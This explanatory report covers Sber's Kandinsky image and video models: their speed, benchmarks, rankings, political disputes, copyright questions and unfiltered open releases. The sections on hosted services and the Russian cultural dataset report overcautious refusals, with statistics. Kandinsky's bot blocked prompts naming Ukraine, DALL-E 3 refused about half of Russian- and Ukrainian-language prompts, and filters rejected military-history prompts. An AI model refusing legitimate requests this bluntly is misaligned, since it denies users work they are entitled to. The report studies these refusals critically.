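Without distillation, version 5.0 generates a clip in 50 steps and runs its network twice per step for classifier-free guidance, for a total of 100 runs. The lab first trained a copy to reproduce the combined result of the two runs in one, which halved the total to 50. It then divided the path from noise to video into segments and trained the model to cross each one in fewer, larger steps, which reduced the total to 16 but made the picture worse. To improve it, the lab trained the model against a discriminator, as it had with Kandinsky Flash. Adding a little noise to both real and generated samples before they reached the discriminator kept the training stable.

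The resulting models are called Video Lite Flash and Video Pro Flash. The table gives the lab's generation times on one H100, in seconds.

| Model and clip | 100 evaluations | 16 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Lite, 5 seconds, 512×768 | 139 | 35 |
| Lite, 10 seconds, 512×768 | 224 | 61 |
| Pro, 5 seconds, 512×768 | 560 | 123 |
| Pro, 10 seconds, 512×768 | 1,158 | 242 |
| Pro, 5 seconds, 768×1280 | 1,241 | 235 |
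| Pro, 10 seconds, 768×1280 | 3,218 | 576 |

The number of evaluations falls more than sixfold, but the time falls only four- to sixfold, partly because encoding the prompt and decoding the video take as long as before. For the ten-second high-resolution clips, the lab also had to move parts of the model in and out of the chip's memory, which adds time. NABLA's effect shows in the Lite rows, where a clip twice as long takes only 1.6 times as long to generate.

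The lab's own side-by-side test of Lite Flash found a moderate drop in visual quality, mainly in fine detail, consistency over time and complicated prompts, although the lab claims in the report's introduction that 16 evaluations preserve quality. Short clips with simple prompts suffered least.

### The lab's tests of version 5.0

For most of its video tests, the lab used about 1,000 prompts from MovieGen, a set Meta published with its own video model. Raters saw two clips in random order. They judged the visuals before seeing the prompt, so that a mismatch with the text would not affect their ratings. They then judged how well each clip followed the prompt.

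The largest test compared Lite with OpenAI's Sora. Its 44 trained raters spent 239 hours on 1,002 pairs of clips and made about 65,000 judgments. Five raters saw each pair, so each answered about 13 questions on it. The judgments are therefore far from independent, and the number of prompts better measures the test's size. Raters agreed about 71% of the time, which is reasonable for questions of taste. The lab published the results as charts for each criterion and named no overall winner in the text.

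The lab did not specify which version of Sora it used. It was most likely the original, because *Kandinsky 6.0 Video*, from the same lab, lists "Sora" and "Sora 2" as separate systems. The version matters because OpenAI's newer video models were much stronger by the end of 2025.

The other tests were simpler, covering only visual quality, motion and prompt following. Raters preferred Lite to three of Alibaba's Wan models (2.1 14B, 2.2 5B and 2.2 A14B) for visual quality and motion, but Wan followed prompts better. The lab's claim on its *Kandinsky 5.0* project page that Lite outperforms Wan 2.1 14B and Wan 2.2 5B is therefore too broad. Raters also preferred Pro to Wan 2.2 A14B and to Google's Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast for visual quality and motion, but both Google models followed prompts significantly better.

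Raters preferred Lite's motion in 59% of cases and that of the older 4.1 Video in 28%. Lite's videos also looked better, but the two models tied on following prompts.

### Independent rankings

Kandinsky does less well in public votes. On LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025), visitors compare clips from two models and vote for one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. On 12 December 2025, two Kandinsky entries ranked 14th and 22nd of 26, with ratings of 1205 and 1121. They were probably 5.0 Pro and 5.0 Lite, the lab's newest video models at the time. The leader, a Google model, was 178 points ahead of the better Kandinsky entry. On the usual Elo scale, that means Kandinsky would win about one in four votes between the two.

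Six of Google's seven entries ranked above both Kandinsky models. This suggests that most people would have preferred Google's clips overall, but it doesn't refute the lab's test against Veo 3, since each vote covers the whole clip and weak prompt following can outweigh a better picture. OpenAI's three entries were rated 1356, 1325 and 1065. If the lowest was the original Sora, the lab had chosen to test against a model already near the bottom of the table.

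Kandinsky's better entry scored highest of the four with an open licence, 79 points above Alibaba's Wan. This was a strong result for a laboratory much less well known than its rivals, and it broadly supports the lab's claims against Wan.

Kandinsky had lost that lead by September 2026, when its two entries had fallen to 37th and 43rd of 48 on the same site, now called Arena, with ratings of 1172 and 1113. MiniMax H3, a model with downloadable weights from a Chinese company, was rated 1462. Kandinsky's better entry would win about one vote in eight against the new leader, again a Google model. These figures predate Kandinsky 6.0.

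### Version 6.0: video with sound

Kandinsky 6.0 Video (October 2026) generates video and sound together, including speech with matching lip movements. The lab kept the video network from 5.0 and built a smaller network of the same kind for sound, which it trained from scratch on 40 million audio tracks. It then connected the two networks so that video and audio tokens attend to each other in every block. This way, the sound of a hoof can coincide with the hoof touching the ground.

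The lab used 7 million clips with sound for the joint training. If people appeared in a clip, their lips had to match the speech reasonably well. About a quarter of the clips showed no faces. The lab added different amounts of noise to the picture and the sound. When the picture was fairly clear and the sound was mostly noise, the model had to predict the sound from the picture, and vice versa.

The lab also raised the prompt limit from 256 tokens to 1,024. It had blamed the old limit for poor prompt following in 5.0. Raters found that 6.0 Pro followed prompts much better than 5.0 Pro and produced better pictures.

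The model makes five-second clips at 864 by 480 pixels, and a separate network enlarges them to Full HD. A distilled version of Pro needs 10 model evaluations to make a clip. Making and enlarging a clip with this version takes 133 seconds on an H100, just over six minutes on an RTX 4090 gaming card, and about 19 minutes on a cheaper RTX 5060 Ti with 16 gigabytes of memory. In the lab's test, the distilled version was about as good as the full one.

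The lab compared 6.0 Pro with several rivals, usually using at least 200 pairs per question. The table shows three of the text-to-video comparisons.

| Rival | Raters preferred Kandinsky for | Raters preferred the rival for |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.6 | following the prompt, especially for sound | visual quality, fewer visual errors, sound quality |
| LTX 2.5 | visual quality, motion, speech, overall usefulness | synchronisation, sound quality, following the prompt for sound |
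| Veo 3.1 Fast | fewer visual errors, camera movement | following the prompt, speech, synchronisation, sound quality, overall usefulness |

Many of the differences were small, and most comparisons with Kling on sound ended in a tie. Google's model won on how well the clip solved the task as a whole, which is probably what matters most to users.

The lab also ran VABench, an automatic test of video with sound. Kandinsky beat LTX 2.5 on both lip movements and synchronisation, although human raters had found LTX better synchronised. The lab had used the same two measures to select its training clips, so the model may have learned to do well on them in particular, and the human votes are better evidence.

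There is little independent evidence on Kandinsky 6.0 so far. MiniMax H3, Pika H3 Flex and four LTX models take the first six places in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which ranks open models by public vote. Either the site has not rated Kandinsky 6.0, or the model scores below versions of LTX that it beat on visual quality in the lab's tests.

### Version 6.5: several reference pictures

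Kandinsky 6.5 Video (November 2026) doubles the maximum clip length to ten seconds and raises the resolution to up to 2K. It is also the first Kandinsky video model that can work from several reference photos at once. According to Sber's announcement on CNews, it keeps the appearance of everyone in the photos consistent throughout the clip, which would let a user reuse the same character across videos.

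Sber has not explained how the model takes a fixed last frame as well as a first one. The experiments with version 6.0 suggest this could be done simply, by giving a second finished picture the time code of the final frame. Sber has not disclosed the model's size, and the model has not yet appeared in a public ranking under its own name.

### Models for robots and cars

The lab has also adapted its video models to simulate the physical world. In August 2026 it released Kandinsky WM 1.0, a family of open models based on 5.0 Video Lite. CNews reported that the lab trained them further on footage from robots, self-driving cars and industrial processes. Developers can use them to generate scenes that are too rare or dangerous to film, then train robots on those scenes. The clips have to be physically correct as well as convincing, because a robot trained on impossible movements will learn the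 wrong behavior.

WM 1.5, from December 2026, focuses on driving. It generates the view from a car's camera and changes the scene as the driver steers, accelerates or brakes, according to CNews. It has to respond to new instructions while the video is running, whereas an ordinary video model receives its whole prompt at the start.

Andrey Ivanyuta, who leads the team, told the news site Vesti that the developers had used data on car accidents (Mulko, 2026). He said the model works almost in real time and that its videos, once limited to five seconds, can now continue indefinitely. He gave no figure for how long such a scene stays realistic. The team plans to shrink the model further and install it in cars, where it would simulate several versions of a difficult situation before the car responds.

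## How has Kandinsky dealt with political and copyrighted images?

The rules on sensitive pictures have depended largely on where someone uses Kandinsky, because Sber can change within minutes what its own apps and websites generate, but cannot do this for a model that people have downloaded. The best-known dispute was over the free image generator on Sberbank's website.

### The Mironov complaint

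On 26 April 2023, Sergei Mironov, who led the party A Just Russia – For Truth in the lower house of parliament, said he had asked Russia's prosecutor general to investigate Sberbank and decide whether Kandinsky 2.1's output was lawful. According to Trevelyan's *Zombie alert* (2023), a Reuters story, Mironov said the model could not draw the white, blue and red flag when a user typed "Russian flag". The prompts "Donbas is Russia" and "I love Donbas" produced pictures in Ukrainian colours. Donbas is a region of eastern Ukraine that Russia partly occupies and claims as its own. The prompt "I am a Z-patriot", which refers to the letter Russia uses as a symbol of its war, produced a zombie-like creature.

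In a tweet reproduced in VOI's *Politicians Complain About Kandinsky 2.1, For Resulting From Zombie Images About Russia* (2023), Mironov said experts had compiled a detailed sample of the model's pictures. He said the sample showed a deliberately negative image of Russia and a positive one of "unfriendly" countries, Moscow's term for states that have imposed sanctions on it.

Reuters tried the Z-patriot prompt itself and got four young people with their mouths wide open and teeth bared, holding an inaccurate Russian flag in front of an onion-domed church. The result supports the complaint about the flag, but it neither confirms nor refutes the claim about the zombie, because the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

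Mironov suspected that Sber had based the model on designs from unfriendly states that were waging an "informational and mental war" against Russia. He feared that schoolchildren would not learn what their own flag looked like and would think Russia was scientifically backward.

He was partly right about the foreign designs, since Kandinsky 2.1 relied on CLIP, an American network that links words to pictures. If most of the photographs captioned "Donbas" in the training data show Ukrainian flags, a model will connect the two without anyone intending it. A prompt of just "Z" may produce zombies in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

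There is much less evidence of hostile intent. The news site The Insider found that Kandinsky also got other countries' flags wrong. It drew the Italian flag with horizontal stripes, so it looked Hungarian, and the French flag in colours that made it look Ukrainian. Russia counts both France and Italy as unfriendly, so a model designed to flatter such countries should have drawn their flags better. The French example also weakens the Donbas complaint, because it shows that the model could produce Ukrainian colours for a prompt unrelated to Ukraine.

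Flags are hard for image models because the order and direction of the stripes must be exactly right. The single image embedding in version 2.1 could easily keep a flag's colours but lose their order. The Insider noted that Midjourney, an American image generator, makes similar mistakes with flags of more than two colours. Mironov said that Kandinsky drew the Ukrainian and American flags correctly, but the Ukrainian flag has only two stripes, and the American one is so common in online pictures that a model has many chances to learn it. The Insider showed only two wrong flags, so its test was no more systematic than Mironov's.

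VOI reported that Sberbank had not responded to Reuters' request for comment. No later reply from the bank or decision by the prosecutor general appears to be public.

### The blocking of Putin images

Until the complaint, according to The Insider, the service filtered out genitalia, pornography and violence but little else. Users amused themselves by asking for nude pictures of President Vladimir Putin, and in mid-April the service still produced them. On 26 April, the day Mironov announced his complaint, it began returning a Russian flag instead, with the colours in the right order. About 20 minutes later, it began returning flower meadows.

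Nobody can retrain an image model in 20 minutes, so the developers must have added a rule outside the model that recognised the request and returned something harmless. This also explains why they could block the Putin pictures that day while the model kept drawing the Russian flag incorrectly. The correct flag was presumably a ready-made image, whereas teaching the model to draw one would have taken more training.

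At first the rule covered only Putin, and the service still made nude pictures of other politicians, including former president Dmitry Medvedev and Mironov himself. While The Insider was publishing its article, the service also began returning flowers for one such request about Medvedev.

The Insider linked the block to the complaint. The timing makes this plausible, but according to press reports, the complaint concerned flags and patriotic slogans, not nudity. The developers may instead have reacted to the sudden attention. There are good reasons to block nude pictures of any real person, but oddly, the rule initially protected only one man.

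Sber was more lenient than Midjourney about banning users. Midjourney banned users who asked for violent images or pictures of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, whereas no Kandinsky user had reported a ban.

### What the hosted services refuse

In November 2023, Putin warned at Sber's AI Journey conference about the dangers of American language models. A month later, in the Moscow Times opinion article *Why Putin’s Faith in Russia’s ‘Homegrown Midjourney’ Is Misplaced*, Ben Dubow tested whether Russian image models gave a more Russian view of events. He ran each prompt five times and chose representative pictures. When he typed "special military operation", the Kremlin's name for the war in Ukraine, Kandinsky drew a generic modern soldier. ChatGPT and Shedevrum, an image generator from the Russian technology company Yandex, refused the prompt.

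For "Euromaidan", the Ukrainian protest movement of 2013–14, Kandinsky generated an image of an elderly woman in a desolate war zone under EU flags. Dubow considered this close to the usual Russian view, but Midjourney also depicted chaos when he prompted it in English. For "colour revolutions", the pro-democracy movements in countries near Russia, Kandinsky's output reflected the literal meaning of "colour". Dubow concluded that the Russian models were only slightly more likely to match Russian interpretations than Western ones. He used so few prompts that these results are better treated as examples than as a measurement.

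*Generic visuality of war?* (2025) provides much better evidence. In the first half of March 2024, Makhortykh and Bareikytė sent the same prompts to Midjourney and Kandinsky's Telegram bot, asking for a professional photo of a Ukrainian city. The prompts covered all 246 combinations of 41 cities and towns, three conditions (under attack, occupied or liberated) and two powers (Russia and NATO). They had planned to include Ukraine as a third power, but Kandinsky rejected prompts that contained the word "Ukraine".

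Kandinsky answered 51% of the prompts, while Midjourney answered all of them. Kandinsky blocked every prompt about Russian attacks, which were real events, but allowed some about invented NATO attacks on Ukrainian cities. The prompts about Russian attacks would make up about a third of its refusals if each combination counted once.

However, the refusals did not consistently follow the Kremlin's line. Kandinsky also blocked some prompts about cities "liberated" by Russia, the official Russian wording, and answered some about cities "occupied" by Russia, a description that Makhortykh and Bareikytė say may be illegal in Russia. The most likely explanation is a crude filter meant to block the topic of the war altogether.

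The developers' 2024 paper, *Kandinsky 3*, describes one such filter, which used CLIP to screen both prompts and finished pictures for sexual content. A filter of this kind usually measures how close a text or picture is to a set of unwanted topics and blocks anything too close, so a small change to a prompt, such as a different city name, can get it blocked. This would fit the audit's uneven results, but Sber has not published its rules for political prompts.

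An American system, apparently OpenAI's DALL-E 3, also refuses many prompts about Russia and Ukraine. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that it refused 50% of prompts written in Russian about Russia and 52% of those written in Ukrainian about Ukraine, but fewer than 17% of those for English-speaking countries. Google's Imagen 3 refused none. The prompts differed from those in the war audit, so the refusal rates cannot be used to judge which service is stricter. Still, a refusal rate of about half is not in itself evidence of Russian state censorship, and the complete block on prompts about Russian attacks is stronger evidence.

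A company in Sber's position can get into political trouble in Russia for refusing to generate a picture as well as for generating the wrong one. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024) reports that Valery Fadeyev, head of the president's Human Rights Council, criticised the Russian voice assistants Alisa and Marusya in May 2024. They had not answered questions about whom Donbas belonged to or what had happened in Bucha, a Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. Fadeyev compared them unfavourably with ChatGPT, whose answers had given both sides.

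The March 2024 audit appears to be the latest published test of Kandinsky's refusals. It predates every model from 4.0 onwards and the move to GigaChat as the main public service. Nobody seems to have tried the same prompts on GigaChat in 2025 or 2026, or tested whether newer versions draw the Russian flag correctly.

### The Russian cultural dataset

For version 5.0, Kandinsky Lab built a dataset of 768,555 images and 229,504 video scenes on what it calls the "Russian cultural code". *Kandinsky 5.0* defines this code as features linked to faith, language, historical memory, nature, architecture and personality, among other things. Annotators chose the material by hand for its relevance and visual quality, and left out anything with watermarks or subtitles.

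They also wrote the descriptions themselves in Russian, and software translated them into English, with special treatment for proper names. The lab used captions written by AI models for most of its other training data, and these can miss cultural details. For instance, a general captioning model might call a samovar a metal urn, and an image model trained on that caption would not learn the right word.

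The dataset equals about 0.15% of the images and 0.09% of the video scenes in the lab's main collections. The lab used it both in the main training and in separate fine-tuning, where a small dataset can have a much larger effect. The lab published no comparison of the model with and without this material, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Kandinsky was fairly good at Russian subjects before then. *Kandinsky 5.0* says version 3.1, from April 2024, improved on them. In *RusCode* (2025), people compared pairs of pictures generated from 1,250 prompts about Russian culture and chose the one that better matched the description. Version 3.1 and Yandex's YandexART 2 clearly beat DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3. Refusals may explain part of the gap, since the test counted a blocked prompt as a bad result and automatic filters often reacted wrongly to military history and historical figures.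 Midjourney v6, for example, accepted only 974 of the prompts.

These efforts would address some of Mironov's complaints, but the lab does not present the dataset as a response to him. A Russian company also has a commercial reason to serve Russian users well.

### Training data and copyright

Kandinsky Lab took the images for version 5.0 from open datasets, including LAION and COYO, and from unnamed "large online image repositories". The video scenes came from open datasets and unnamed "large video platforms". The lists of web addresses and captions that make up LAION and COYO are open, but the pictures at those addresses usually still belong to whoever made them.

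The lab used two networks to filter out watermarked material. One classified whole pictures as watermarked or not, and the other detected objects resembling watermarks. The lab discarded a picture if either network's score was high enough. For video, it averaged the networks' scores over five frames.

This mainly improves the output, because a model trained on many watermarked pictures learns to draw watermarks. Images without watermarks can still be copyrighted. Under the Russian Civil Code, as in most countries, copyright arises when someone creates a work, without registration or marking. Most film stills and photographs on personal websites have no watermark. A photographer may also sell a clean copy of a picture whose free preview has a watermark, and the filter would remove only the preview. None of the filtering steps the lab describes checks who owns an item or what its licence allows.

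Removing watermarks from training images can make it harder for owners to discover that a developer has used their work. A distorted agency logo in a generated picture is an obvious clue, but a model trained on images without the logo will not produce it.

The lab forbids users to infringe copyright with Kandinsky 5.0. Yet it used a portrait of James Bond to show how the model's pictures improved at each stage of training. The prompt names Bond and describes his blue eyes, dark hair and tuxedo. This shows that the lab was comfortable demonstrating its model with a commercially owned character, and it leaves users with little idea of what the ban covers. The example does not prove infringement, which depends on the country, the picture and how it is used.

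Version 6.5 can look up reference pictures of famous people and characters, CNews reported. Each reference picture is an identifiable file that may have an owner who objects, whereas with ordinary training it is usually hard to trace a result to one source among hundreds of millions.

No lawsuit or formal copyright complaint against Sber over Kandinsky appears to be on public record, and no court has examined whether the training was lawful. Rights holders would also find it hard to bring a case while Sber does not disclose its image and video sources. As for ownership of the generated pictures, Russia's Civil Code treats the person whose creative work produced a piece as its author, and a short prompt may not involve enough creative work to qualify.

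### Version 5.0 without filters

The developers became more permissive in their open releases over time. In 2023, Arkhipkin and colleagues said they had removed harmful and offensive samples from version 3.0's training data. They warned against using the model for blackmail, fraud, disinformation or inciting hatred, and said that the user was entirely responsible for any misuse. They also advised developers to add their own filters, because carefully written prompts could still produce unwanted pictures. The 2024 paper repeated much of this and added the CLIP filters.

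Kandinsky Lab left built-in content filters out of version 5.0, arguing that this would encourage innovation, advance the field and lead people to engage critically with the technology. Users are liable for what they generate, and the lab prohibits disinformation, harassment and anything illegal.

Kandinsky's report is inconsistent about safeguards. The overview promises "runtime safeguards", and the chapter on uses mentions specific safeguards for personal and copyrighted material. The ethics chapter describes neither and says there are no built-in filters. The lab may have meant safeguards in Sber's hosted services, but it does not say so.

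The main objection to the ban is that the lab cannot enforce it on downloaded models. Sber receives every prompt sent to its hosted service and can block it, as it did with the Putin pictures. But a downloaded model runs on someone else's computer, where the lab cannot see the prompts or the results, and it cannot recall copies that people already have. The MIT licence also contains no rules on acceptable use. In practice, only the law of their own country restricts what these users generate.

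A built-in filter would not have solved this, since people who run open software can change it, so the lab's decision is less reckless than it may sound. But a filter that is on by default stops careless users and those without technical skills, and it gives developers who build apps on the model a safer starting point. Cleaning the training data is harder to undo, because the model never learns the material. For version 5.0, the lab describes filters for watermarks, picture quality, excessive text and overly simple images, but none for abusive content, though it may have removed such content without mentioning it. Makhortykh and Bareikytė note that LAION-5B is more likely to contain offensive and illegal material, including child sexual abuse images, but the lab does not say which LAION collection it used.

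The risks have grown as Sber has released more specialised tools. Kandinsky Avatar 1.0, which Sber has made openly available, turns a photo and a sound recording into a video of a talking person, as Монахова reports in *Сбер открыл доступ к нейросети Kandinsky Avatar 1.0*. It is useful for presenters and teachers, but also for anyone who wants to fake a video of someone saying something they never said.

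The lack of filters also has a political benefit. In March 2024, users could not depict a Russian attack on a Ukrainian city through Sber's Telegram bot. Sber, a state-controlled Russian bank, now gives away the open 5.0 models, which have no such block, though they may still draw the scene badly if their training data included few suitable pictures.

### Stereotypes

Kandinsky Lab acknowledges that version 5.0 often reproduces stereotypes. Simple prompts such as "teacher", "beautiful man", "smart person" or "Asian" tend to produce people who look alike. The lab attributes this to the training data, which reflects what is most common online. When a prompt doesn't specify a person's age, sex or ethnicity, the model tends to default to the most familiar one.

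The bias varies by subject. The lab's examples for "a doctor" include people of different sexes and races. The lab recommends that users ask for diversity explicitly, which works only if they notice what is missing. It published sample pictures but no counts, so it is impossible to say how strong the bias is or whether it has decreased since earlier versions.

In their war audit, Makhortykh and Bareikytė found stereotypes of another kind in the 2024 service. Ruined buildings made up more than 70% of the elements they identified in Kandinsky's pictures of Ukrainian cities. Religious symbols, usually Orthodox churches, were the next most common, and people rarely appeared. Kandinsky nearly always showed the cities from above in gloomy light, which the researchers associate with old clichés about a backward Eastern Europe. Midjourney sometimes made the opposite mistake and drew ruined cities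 such as Mariupol as sunny and intact when the prompt described them as occupied by Russia.
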